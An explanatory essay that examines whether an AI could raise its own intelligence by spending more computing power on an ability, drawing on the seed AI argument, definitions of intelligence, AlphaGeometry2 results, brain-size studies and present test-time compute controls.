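# Can an AI make itself more intelligent by applying more computing power to one of its abilities, and what limits this?

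## What does it mean for an AI to apply more computing power to one of its abilities?

An artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computer chips, and its operators can give it more of them, which nobody can do for a brain. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists this difference first in its survey of the ways a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one. Some writers went further and concluded from this that an AI might make itself more intelligent by sending computing power to whichever of its abilities needed it and adding hardware when it ran short, and that the added intelligence might help it do so again. An AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself in this way is called a seed AI, a term that LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

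An ability here means one cognitive function of a system, such as proving theorems or writing code. Applying more computing power to it can mean at least three things: letting the system work longer on a problem, training it further, or searching for a better design. These leave the system in quite different states. Arguments about self-improvement go wrong when they assume that a single method needs as little computing power as one of these and has the lasting effect of another.

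### Compute, weights, training and inference

Compute is short for computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people use the word both for the number of calculations a processor can perform and for the chips that perform them. The relevant meaning here is the number of arithmetic operations that a system performs, or can perform per second.

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights largely determine how the system responds to a given input. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on billions or trillions of examples. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then usually fine-tune the model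 by training it further on narrower material, such as a large collection of radiological images.

Inference is the use of a finished model. If training is like a student's years of study, inference is like the exam, and applying more computing power is like allowing three hours instead of one, which may well raise the mark. The student remembers the exam afterwards, but inference ordinarily leaves a model's weights unchanged. Developers can add a memory where the system stores notes for later use, which is useful but not equivalent to more training.

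Extra computing power when answering helps because many current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning steps answered "a sugar cube" and then gave reasons for that answer. A reasoning model used more inference compute to check a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

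Whether extra chips help depends on how the work can be divided. Addressing wedding invitations is parallel work, which different workers or processors can do at the same time, so ten people can finish a stack in about a tenth of the time one person needs. Painting two coats on a wall is serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before, so ten painters still have to wait for the first coat to dry before they can apply the second. Most tasks mix the two, and Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967, gives the speed-up that extra processors can bring to such tasks. Sotala suggests that greater serial speed would let a digital mind have more thoughts in the same time, while greater parallel power would let it follow more trains of thought at once.

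### One weak geometer, three ways to spend

Suppose a model is weak at geometry proofs and someone gives it 100 times its usual compute. The result depends on where the compute goes. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates each case with measurements. It describes a Google DeepMind program that solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world contest for secondary-school students. General reasoning models have since reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems too, but AlphaGeometry2 is a clearer example because its parts are separate and its developers measured several of them individually.

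The program's language model proposes an auxiliary construction, which is an extra point that the problem does not mention, such as the midpoint of a side. A symbolic engine then applies a fixed set of deduction rules to the diagram until no new fact follows. The problem is solved if the statement to prove is among the facts. Otherwise, the language model proposes another construction and the engine runs again.

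The simplest way to use more computing power is to spend it on inference for the problem at hand. With one attempt per problem, always taking the model's most likely output, AlphaGeometry2's language models solved 2 of the 26 olympiad problems that need an auxiliary construction. With 32 attempts per problem, they solved 9. The second run also used a setting that makes the output more random, because otherwise all 32 attempts would be the same.

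Attempts of this kind can run in parallel. A tree search adds a serial part, because each round of proposals builds on the constructions from the previous round. For a single search tree, Chervonyi and colleagues got the best result with a search four rounds deep that kept 128 partial solutions and drew 32 samples. With more samples or more partial solutions, the system solved no additional problems. A hundred times more computing power might therefore help a great deal or not at all, depending on how much the system was already using.

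The extra attempts give users some proofs they did not have before, but they do not change the model's weights. With only one attempt at a new problem, the model is as weak at geometry as it was before.

**Extra training.** Extra computing power can instead go into enlarging or further training the part of the system that serves the ability. AlphaGeometry2's language models were trained on about 300 million machine-generated theorems, compared with 100 million for its predecessor. Larger models predicted proofs better, including the proofs of real olympiad problems. The symbolic engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems in the full olympiad set. With a language model trained for only 250 steps and a tree search to guide the attempts, it solved 27.

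In this case the model's weights have changed, so the improvement applies to every later problem without repeating the training. Each use can take more computation, however, because a larger model performs more operations. *InternGeometry*, a prover presented in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has 32 billion parameters (roughly, weights), compared with 3.3 billion for AlphaGeometry2, and it writes about 90,000 tokens, or word fragments, on an average attempt at an olympiad problem. Its developers do not regard the extra computation as a drawback. They also point out that AlphaGeometry2's own computation grows with the number of search configurations multiplied by the numbers of trees and models.

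Compute can also go into research that yields a better design. One example is AlphaGeometry2's symbolic engine. In the old engine, the work of searching for similar triangles could, in the worst case, grow with the eighth power of the number of points in the diagram, so doubling the points multiplied the work by 256. The new engine goes through all triples of points, computes a label for each triangle's shape, and reports a match when the same label appears twice. The number of triples grows roughly with the third power of the number of points, so doubling the points multiplies that part of the work by about eight. The engineers also rewrote the core computation in a faster programming language. In a test of 25 problems on the same machine, the average running time fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4.

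The program itself has changed here, and the change lasts. On its own, the faster engine solves only 16 of the 50 problems, compared with 14 for the old one, because the engineers kept its logical strength about the same. It mostly reaches the same conclusions sooner. The saved time is useful for making more attempts during a search, or for generating more theorems to train the language model, since the same engine produces the training data. A redesign like this therefore makes both of the other uses of compute more efficient.

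People redesigned the engine, but in the seed AI argument the AI does the redesigning, using its own compute to run experiments on candidate designs. This research can fail, so using a hundred times as much compute on it may leave the model no better at geometry. Even if the research succeeds, nothing improves until someone, or the AI itself, puts the new design into use.

These uses can overlap. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference compute that improves a deployed model's answers from inference compute that a laboratory spends as part of a larger training programme. A proof that took 100 times the usual compute to find can become a training example, but training a model on it is a separate step that requires more compute.

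### Two definitions of intelligence

Whether any of this made the system more intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence, and two common definitions lead to opposite conclusions about whether adding hardware counts.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, worked through dozens of existing definitions and arrived at one that concerns success: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also wrote it as a formula,

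$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment (any well-defined task or world that a computer could simulate), and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. No one can calculate K exactly, so we can reason with this definition but not use it as a test. The sum does not include compute, so an agent's score depends on what it achieves, regardless of how much compute it uses.

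Other definitions of intelligence take into account the resources used. Legg and Hutter quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Under such a definition, the relevant measure is success per unit of compute, which AI researchers call algorithmic efficiency.

The geometry results show how much the two definitions can differ. If one attempt at each of the 26 problems counts as one unit of compute, the single-attempt run solved 2 problems with one unit, and the 32-attempt run solved 9 with 32 units, or about 0.28 per unit. The number of problems solved more than quadrupled, while the number solved per unit fell to about a seventh. Under the first definition, the system did better at geometry with more compute, but under the second it did worse.

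If intelligence is defined as efficiency, adding hardware does not generally make a system more intelligent by itself. If efficiency means success within a fixed budget of operations, this is true by definition, because the new hardware falls outside the budget. If it means the ratio of success to compute, adding hardware could raise it only where success grew faster than the compute spent. A trivial exception is a machine that was too small to load the program. Redesign does count as a gain in efficiency. Extra training may also count, depending on whether one includes the compute used for training or only the compute used to run the system.

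Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence should not include resource limits. If every real agent faces such limits anyway, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If some new kind of computer removed them, the resulting machines would be enormously capable, and it would be strange to deny that they were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence by the resources a mind uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, no one would think it cleverer than a human because its brain was smaller. One objection is that a gigantic table of stored answers could score very well under a definition based on success, even though nothing in it resembles thought. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence because what matters to them is that the machine solves the problems.

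The success definition is better for asking whether an AI can make itself more intelligent with more compute, mainly because the efficiency definition rules out gains from added compute alone. Efficiency should still be measured separately. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Both count as gains in intelligence under the success definition, but only the gain from algorithms counts under the efficiency definition.

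The success definition also requires a "wide range", so even a large gain in one ability is not yet much of a gain in intelligence. AlphaGeometry2 in its full configuration solves 42 of the 50 olympiad problems, slightly more than the 40.9 of an average gold medallist, but its formal language cannot state a problem about inequalities. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about IQ tests, on which a bundle of special-purpose programs might earn a respectable score and be next to useless at anything else.

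### The claims that the seed AI argument needs

Showing that a system with more compute will keep making itself more intelligent requires establishing five claims. Each claim builds on the one before it, but evidence for one gives little support for the next.

1. *Compute can be directed.* The system, or something acting for it, can send additional compute to a chosen ability. In AlphaGeometry2 the engineers decided where it went.
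2. *Directed compute buys performance.* The ability improves when it gets more compute, and goes on improving over a range wide enough to matter. The search that stopped gaining from more samples shows how this can fail.
3. *The gain lasts.* The improvement survives after the extra compute has moved elsewhere. Extra thinking does not meet this condition unless something carries its results into the weights or the program.
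4. *The gain spreads.* A system that has become better at one thing becomes better at others, or else it can repeat the process for each ability in turn at a bearable cost.
5. *The gain helps to produce the next one.* Sotala's example is an AI that improves its pattern recognition, uses it to notice inefficiencies in its own workings, and by correcting those frees processing time in which to notice more. Each round has to return enough to pay for another, or the process dies away.

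## Why did early writers expect extra hardware to make a seed AI more intelligent?

Yudkowsky (1998) made an early version of the argument in *Singularity Analysis*, a reply to the philosopher Max More, who accepted that AI would one day match human intelligence but doubted that it would then quickly become far more intelligent. The essay describes how a self-improving AI's intelligence would change over time, including the role of computing power. Yudkowsky called it "a series of educated guesses", and it reports no experiments.

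### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky's account relates three quantities. Power is the raw computing power available to the AI. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence depends on both, and it also affects efficiency, because a more intelligent AI can write better code for itself. He wrote no equations for this, but his description amounts to

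$$I = f(P, E), \qquad E = g(I)$$

where I is intelligence, P is power and E is efficiency, and where f and g both rise when the quantities inside them rise.

The two relations form a loop in which a gain in intelligence raises efficiency, which raises intelligence again. If each gain leads to another half as large, the gains add up to twice the first one and progress dwindles. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process sustains itself, and he called the level at which this begins the Transcend Point.

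Yudkowsky assumed that a seed AI's hardware would be fixed in the short term, or at least limited, even if the limit was the whole Internet. Computing power would grow over months as chips improved, and would grow sharply only once the AI was intelligent enough to advance chip technology itself. Until then, extra hardware comes from outside the AI's cycle of self-improvement. It raises intelligence at the existing level of efficiency, and the more intelligent system may then find improvements to its code that it had missed. Yudkowsky thought that raw computing power might affect the AI's progress as much as all the details of its architecture.

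An AI that could not get more hardware might use more time instead. If it spent ten times as long searching for improvements, it could search ten times as widely and get the same results as a machine with ten times the computing power.

### More neurons in one module

Yudkowsky expected more computing power to make a mind more intelligent, and not merely faster, because of how he thought the human brain works. He claimed that human intelligence is easy to enhance by giving more neurons to one cognitive module, a part of the brain that specialises in one function. He thought the process that wires the brain during development could organise at least twice the usual number of neurons in a module without any change to the brain's overall design.

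He expected such a person to use the ability faster, search more widely, and feel much less effort. He also expected finer perception, which he thought came closest to a true improvement in smartness. The person would break a concept into its parts almost at once and could then think in terms of them. To illustrate this, he compared six billion people who know a trillion words but have no concept of letters with an AI that has heard only a hundred words but has worked out what letters are. The AI can do more with far less experience. If he was right, giving one module more computing power could change what a mind can think, as well as how quickly it thinks.

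The evidence for this was thin. In a note beside the claim, Yudkowsky gave it a high probability and mentioned evidence he had personally witnessed, but the note does not describe that evidence. He conceded that the claim was "difficult to formally prove without further experimentation".

Some of the expected effects carry over to machines more easily than others. A search that runs on more processors can examine more possibilities in the same time. Yudkowsky could point to Deep Thought, a chess computer of the late 1980s, which had shown that enough brute-force computation in a simple search qualitatively improves play. He had no such example for finer perception. Extra processors alone do not lead a program to form the concept of a letter. The program also needs a learning procedure that turns the extra capacity into better concepts. Yudkowsky thought that the developmental process that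 wires the neurons does this in the brain.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration also comes from chess. He imagined the world champion Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, as a single player. When this player wonders how to get a queen onto a certain square, he loses awareness for a fraction of a second while the machine part examines a million moves. With closer integration, he would not notice the search. Every position he considered would already reflect a million possibilities, and the dozen he looked at would be the most likely positions five moves ahead.

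The combined player is stronger because human judgement directs a fast search. More computing power therefore plausibly helps a mind with general intelligence more than it helps a program that can only play chess. But the AI would already need something like Kasparov's judgement, and the example does not show that more computing power would produce it.

### Moving power between subsystems

Four years later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) placed these ideas within a longer theory of the mind as a set of interdependent subsystems. He wrote that brains are very poor at diverting processing power from one subsystem to another in real time. For example, someone doing mental arithmetic cannot use the neurons that normally recognise faces. A computer can run different programs on the same processors, so it can in principle give any subsystem more time or more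 processors when needed.

He described how an AI might learn to do this, using an imaginary system named Aisa. Aisa notices that spending spare computing power on a certain subprocess produces a certain kind of thought, and that such thoughts help in certain situations. It then directs spare power to the subprocess in those situations. Aisa needs spare computing power and a way to tell useful thoughts from useless ones, but it doesn't need to understand why the subprocess works or change its own code.

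Yudkowsky also expected a machine to absorb new hardware, whereas a human brain loses neurons as it ages. An AI project with an important result might attract the money to buy or rent many more computers, which might give the AI hundreds of times as much computing power. He doubted that a project would want to divide its hardware among several AIs. He argued that people tackle difficult problems in groups because they can't make one bigger person, and that one human has a much greater advantage over six chimpanzees than six humans have over one human.

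To show how fast hardware can grow, he compared human evolution with Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. The transition from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans, took about five million years. In that time, the capacity of the skull relative to body size tripled. The prefrontal part of the brain also doubled relative to what one would expect in a primate with a brain as large as ours. Multiplying the two gives a sixfold increase. Yudkowsky assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, so the time that Moore's law needs for the same growth is

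$$1.5 \times \log_2 6 \approx 1.5 \times 2.58 \approx 3.9 \text{ years}$$

His arithmetic is correct. Moore's law is also often quoted with a doubling time of two years, which gives about 5.2 years instead, but the difference is small compared with five million.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about intelligence. The sixfold figure is for brain volume relative to other primates, not operations per second, and the brain's organisation changed over the same period. Yudkowsky allowed for this by granting that intelligence is more software than hardware. Computing power can evidently grow much faster than brains did, but the calculation doesn't imply that a computer six times as powerful would gain as much intelligence as humans gained over *Australopithecus*. Yudkowsky also believed in 2002 that a human brain had vastly more raw computing power than any supercomputer, so machines would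 need much of that growth just to catch up.

### Reservations in the early texts

Yudkowsky did not think extra hardware would be enough. He wrote in 1998 that if an AI does not understand its own architecture, it can make its existing parts more efficient but cannot design new abilities. He saw a precedent in EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb but could not program new domains for itself. Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would get stuck at the same point, somewhere short of human intelligence, and would improve very rapidly once past it. A wider search might get the AI past that point, but perhaps not if the cause lay deep in its architecture.

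He also thought that self-improvement almost certainly required some minimum of computing power, and that nobody knew how much. A wasteful design would have more room to improve than an efficient one once it started improving itself. A crude imitation of the brain might need a hundred times the brain's computing power and still run very slowly. If it later learned to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, it would need only 1% of the machine to match its old level of intelligence, leaving the rest free. But if human programmers wrote such efficient code that a seed AI reached human-level ability with a tenth of the brain's computing power, it might stay at that level for years if no more hardware was available and it was no better than its creators at writing efficient code.

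The 2002 paper adds a limit that comes from search. An AI might look for improvements to its code by working through the possibilities, much as a simple chess program looks for moves. More computing power would sometimes turn up more improvements, but Yudkowsky described this as "essentially an exponential investment for a linear improvement", and he thought no amount of computing power would find some kinds of improvement. Suppose every chess position allows 30 moves. A plain search that looks *d* moves ahead must examine 30<sup>*d*</sup> positions, so a machine with 900 times the power can search only two moves further. Deep Thought could improve by brute force because its builders could keep multiplying its computing power.

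Yudkowsky (2006) revised some of these opinions. In a mailing list message, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, he warned that "many of my opinions have updated" since 2002. He no longer accepted "complexity" as an explanation of intelligence, because the word doesn't help anyone know what to expect, and he no longer called the growth of human culture exponential.

Yudkowsky still argued from hardware. In the same message, he challenged the AI researcher Eric Baum to try to think his mind onto a hundred times as much brain, the way computer users got a hard drive a hundred times as large every ten years or so. He thought improvements to the brain's built-in software would probably matter even more, but maintained that the possible hardware improvements alone implied an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-sustaining rise in machine intelligence.

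### Working memory and Bostrom's list

By the 2010s, computers were becoming more powerful mostly by using more processors in parallel, which doesn't necessarily make a mind think faster. Sotala suggested that extra parallel power could instead give a mind something like a larger working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. It could then take more things into account when making a decision.

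Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, had already given reasons for this idea. Human performance in many domains correlates with a general factor of intelligence, called *g*. Some theorists relate *g* to working memory capacity, and it also correlates with brain size. Sotala inferred that differences in something like computing power and memory partly predict differences in human intelligence.

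He also cited the neural efficiency hypothesis, that people with a higher *g* use fewer neural resources on a given task. This fits the inference less well because, if it is true, some of what makes a person more intelligent is more like better software than a bigger computer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longer list of hardware advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces it.

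| Advantage | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the elements | Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second | Microprocessors run at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Internal communication | Signals travel at 120 metres a second or less | Optical signals travel at the speed of light |
| Number of elements | Fewer than 100 billion neurons, which have to fit in a skull and live on the body's energy | Hardware can fill a warehouse or more |
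| Storage | Four or five items in working memory, and perhaps a billion bits in long-term memory | Much larger stores with faster access |
| Reliability, lifespan and sensors | Tires after hours of work and decays after decades | Does not tire, and can take data from millions of added sensors |

Most of these entries show enormous differences in physical quantities, but drawing a conclusion about intelligence from them requires another argument. Bostrom reasoned that fairly small changes in brain volume and wiring separate humans from other apes and have had huge consequences, so the far larger changes possible in machines would probably have even greater ones.

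We can't tell from the comparison with apes how much of the difference in intelligence came from brain volume, because the wiring changed too. Bostrom himself mentioned that a human brain is about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's but only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's. He also warned that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's memory chips would be misleading.

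Bostrom listed the freedom to run experiments among the advantages of software. With a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical simulation of a complete brain, researchers could easily try adding neurons to one area of the cortex and see what happened. Yudkowsky's 1998 claim about modules needed this test, but in 2014 nobody yet had the technology to run it.

### The argument in steps

These writers differ in emphasis, but their reasoning fits together as follows.

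1. A system's intelligence depends on its computing power and on how efficiently its program uses that power. This follows largely from what Yudkowsky meant by efficiency.
2. People can add hardware to a machine, and the machine can move computing power between its subsystems, far more easily than either is possible with a brain. This rests on how computers work.
3. A subsystem with more computing power does its work better, and not only sooner. *This rests on analogy* with neurons in a brain module, although chess computers supported it directly in the case of search.
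4. A better subsystem makes the whole mind more intelligent. *This rests on analogy* with human working memory, brain size and *g*.
5. A more intelligent system is better at improving its own code. *This rests on analogy* with human programmers, who have never rewritten their own minds.
6. The improved code adds enough intelligence to make further improvements possible. This was a conjecture about quantities that nobody had measured.

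If the first four premises are true, extra hardware can make a seed AI more intelligent. The last two are needed only to conclude that one gain would lead to a series of others.

### The evidence from brain size

The analogy with brains has some support if larger brains make minds more intelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) was much more cautious about this evidence than he had been in 1998. He wrote that there was little solid data on how human intelligence changes with added neurons when the brain's "software" stays the same, and that he knew relatively little about size as a kind of investment.

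Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thought we could learn very little from this, since most of the difference between the species is almost certainly in the algorithms. Organ size can change quickly under strong selection, so if an *Australopithecus* brain had only needed to become four times larger to be human, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

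Baum had a different explanation, that language let people pass on and improve ways of thinking. Yudkowsky replied that Kanzi, a bonobo, had picked up some parts of human culture but was still far from able to do college-level work. They disagreed about how much of the difference comes from inborn brain software and how much from culture, but neither thought brain size was the main cause.

Yudkowsky did find some support for returns on size in the evolution of the human brain, which uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19%. If additional thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Instead, human brains grew larger and used more energy as they evolved. He concluded that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that larger brains had brought significant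 returns.

The same history is evidence against the view that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, because the whole transition took only a fourfold increase in brain size. But it doesn't show how much size alone contributed. It also doesn't set a clear upper limit on how much size could contribute, since difficult births may have kept heads small even if much larger brains would have been much more intelligent.

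Yudkowsky thought the reverse could also be true, with more hardware making better algorithms more valuable. He compared this with a million-dollar innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1%, which would be a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million but a great one for a company worth $1 billion. He therefore thought that adding a large amount of hardware might by itself set off self-sustaining improvement, but he saw very little way to estimate the probability.

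Researchers measure living people's brain volume with magnetic resonance imaging, give them intelligence tests, and calculate the correlation *r*, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if a larger volume always comes with a proportionally higher score. Both Sotala and Yudkowsky cited a 2005 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel, which pooled 33 samples with 1,530 people and found a correlation of 0.33. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015) covered 88 studies with more than 8,000 people and estimated a lower correlation of 0.24.

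Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and again found a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the analysis with many defensible choices of data and method, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of the reasonable estimates were no higher than 0.26. Selective reporting seemed to have inflated the average somewhat, and newer studies tended to find weaker correlations.

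Other researchers prefer a slightly higher figure. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) cites a reanalysis that found 0.31 among healthy adults and 0.39 in studies with better intelligence tests. It also cites a value of 0.276 from one sample of 18,426 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Researchers disagree only about how strong the association is, and *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (2019) describes it as highly replicable, though modest.

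Brain volume has a correlation of 0.24 with test scores, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in them. On the usual IQ scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score about 103.6 on average. Yudkowsky made a related point about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far more than twice as productive as an average person of his time but does not seem to have needed a brain twice as large. Yudkowsky also noted that a brain 25% larger than average does not automatically make someone superintelligent, because some people have brains that large and are not superintelligent.

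Even a precise figure for the correlation would not show what happens when someone enlarges one module. Some of the correlation may not be an effect of size. Good nutrition in childhood, for example, could give a person both a larger brain and higher scores, and adding neurons would not reproduce its other benefits. Pietschnig and colleagues also looked at whole brains and excluded correlations with the volume of particular areas, so their result does not bear directly on a single module. Volume is a poor guide to how a brain is organised. Men have larger brains than women on average, but the sexes differ little or not at all in mean intelligence, probably because other features of brain structure and connectivity compensate.

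The weak correlation also doesn't show that more hardware would do little for an AI, because how strongly a cause correlates with its effect depends partly on how much the cause varies. Neighbouring gardens get almost the same amount of rain, so rain explains little of the difference between their harvests, but three times as much rain would change every harvest. Healthy human brains vary fairly little in size, while a computer system can get a hundred times as many processors.

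Neurons also differ from processors because their connections store what the brain has learned, in addition to doing its computing. A person with a larger brain has also had years of development to make use of the extra tissue. Adding neurons to a module is therefore more like enlarging part of a neural network and training it further than like giving a finished model more time to think.

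## Can present AI systems direct computing power to a chosen problem or ability?

Yudkowsky's imaginary system Aisa learned to send spare computing power to whichever of its subprocesses would help. People can similarly have a present-day model spend far more inference compute on one question than on another, and the model partly sets the amount itself. Directing compute to a chosen ability is much harder, because a language model doesn't have a separate part for each ability.

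### Four ways to spend inference compute

A language model writes one token at a time. It passes the text through its layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so writing *T* tokens with a model of *N* weights takes roughly

$$C \approx 2NT$$

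operations, leaving aside the extra work of looking back over a long text. A model with 32 billion weights therefore needs about 64 billion operations per token. Since *N* is fixed once training ends, the usual way to spend more on a problem is to generate more tokens. Four common methods arrange those tokens differently.

The simplest method is a longer chain of reasoning, which only repeats the basic step of writing a token. Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, so on the thirtieth line it can still use or correct a result from the third. If the model compares possible answers, it does so in the same text, without an outside procedure.

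In sampling, the software gives the model the same question many times, with some randomness, and then compares the finished answers. It can take a vote and return the most common answer. If ten attempts at a calculation produce 72 four times and six other numbers once each, it returns 72. Voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it suits numbers better than essays. The software can instead use a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a test suite. A verifier can pick out a correct answer that came up only once in a thousand attempts. Where no exact check exists, a second model can score the answers, but the choice then depends on how accurate the scores are.

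Tree search, which AlphaGeometry2 uses to look for auxiliary constructions, tries several next steps for each partial solution. Suppose a search keeps ten partial solutions and asks the model for five ways to continue each. It scores the 50 candidates, keeps the best ten, and repeats. Unlike sampling, which generates whole attempts, tree search can drop a bad start before using compute on the rest. But it has to judge unfinished work, which is often harder than judging a final answer.

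The fourth method runs several copies of a model as agents that work on different parts of a task. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* gives the example of reviewing a proposed change to a program. One agent looks for errors, a second for security problems, and a third for missing tests. The main agent then reconciles duplicate and contradictory findings and writes the final review. All the agents use the same model and tools, but each keeps its own working text, so material from one part of the job doesn't clutter another. OpenAI advises using a single agent when each step depends directly on the previous one.

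Systems can combine these methods, since each sampled attempt can itself be a long chain of reasoning, and so can each agent's work.

### Making a model think longer by force

A reasoning model normally stops thinking and starts its answer when it writes a special token that marks the end of its reasoning. The length of its reasoning therefore depends on ordinary token predictions, which software can override.

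Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed that this can be done simply. They fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. They then controlled the length of its reasoning with a method they named budget forcing. If the reasoning goes over the limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, the software replaces the marker with the word "Wait", several times if needed, and the model continues reasoning.

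Budget forcing raised the model's score on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, or by about two problems. Such a small set gives only a weak measure of how much extra thinking helps, but the result is a convincing demonstration of control, because the same weights produced both scores and the only change was how long the software kept the model working.

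*UniT* (2026) extends the method to a model that makes and edits images. The budget is a number of rounds, and in each round the model writes some reasoning, then makes or edits an image. If the model stops early, the software blocks its end marker and adds the sentence "Let's edit the image" to make it produce another image. The model was trained on sequences averaging 3.6 rounds, but in tests it continued usefully to an average of 4.7. The same setup allows a direct comparison between using the budget to improve an image over successive rounds and using it to make independent images from which the system selects the best.

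### Who decides how much to spend

In commercial systems, the company that trains the model, the customer who builds an application on it, and the model itself together determine how much computing power is used on a problem. The company decides which settings exist and sets the default. The customer chooses a setting, usually called an effort or thinking level. Within that setting, the model reasons longer on some questions than on others.

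OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models lists effort values from none to max, and each model supports some of them. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels for Claude models. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists four, and Google Cloud gives the same four for the later Gemini 3.6 Flash.

| Company | Levels | Examples of defaults | Can the customer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium for GPT-6.1 Sol | Not with GPT-6.2 Astra, which rejects the "none" setting |
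| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high for Claude Fable 5.2, medium for Claude Opus 5.5 | Not with Claude Opus 5.5, but possible with Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below |
| Google | minimal, low, medium, high | high for Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium for Gemini 3.5 Flash | Not with Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so these levels do not set a fixed amount of compute. A Claude model on a low setting still thinks about a hard enough problem, though less than it would on a higher setting. The setting also affects the length of the answer and how often the model uses tools. The same level can mean different amounts of thinking in different models, and Anthropic tells customers to test Claude Sonnet 5.5 afresh rather than reuse their level from its predecessor. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic says the high setting already gives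 most of the gain from raising effort.

Customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro could request a budget of 128 to 32,768 thinking tokens, although Google warned that the model might use more or fewer. With Gemini 3, Google moved from token budgets to thinking levels. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes these levels as a control on the maximum depth of the model's thinking.

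There is a strict limit, but it applies to the total number of tokens the model may write. The software cuts the model off when it reaches that limit. OpenAI warns that this can happen while the model is still reasoning, so the customer pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. It suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out.

Below that limit, the model can vary the length of its reasoning considerably. OpenAI's models use anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude may answer a simple question without thinking at medium effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and always thinks at max effort, with no constraint on depth. Customers can also influence a single answer by adding an instruction such as "Please think hard before responding." to a message. These are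 the companies' accounts of their own products, and they don't show how well the length of the reasoning matches what a problem needs.

Customers can also change the setting during a conversation. With recent OpenAI models, the application inserts an instruction that raises the effort for a difficult step or lowers it for a routine one. The model doesn't have to be involved. A customer could build a tool that lets the model request a higher setting for its next step, but the customer would still have decided to allow it.

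OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode, which is separate from the effort level. OpenAI says this mode does more model work and combines it into the final answer, at a higher cost. It does not explain how the mode combines the work.

Models have the most control over computing power when they can create other agents. Once a customer turns on OpenAI's multi-agent feature, the root agent can start subagents, give them tasks, wait for them and interrupt them, and the subagents can start further subagents. By default, only three subagents can be active at once, but the customer can raise this number, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many agents a run can create in total. OpenAI also uses this arrangement for the "ultra" setting in ChatGPT.

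A model that can delegate to subagents does direct computing power, since it decides which parts of a job get their own subagent. It does so because of its training and instructions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work among parallel subagents, but the model may delegate less often than customers want, so the company suggests a prompt that encourages delegation. Aisa, by contrast, was supposed to discover for itself when extra power was worth using.

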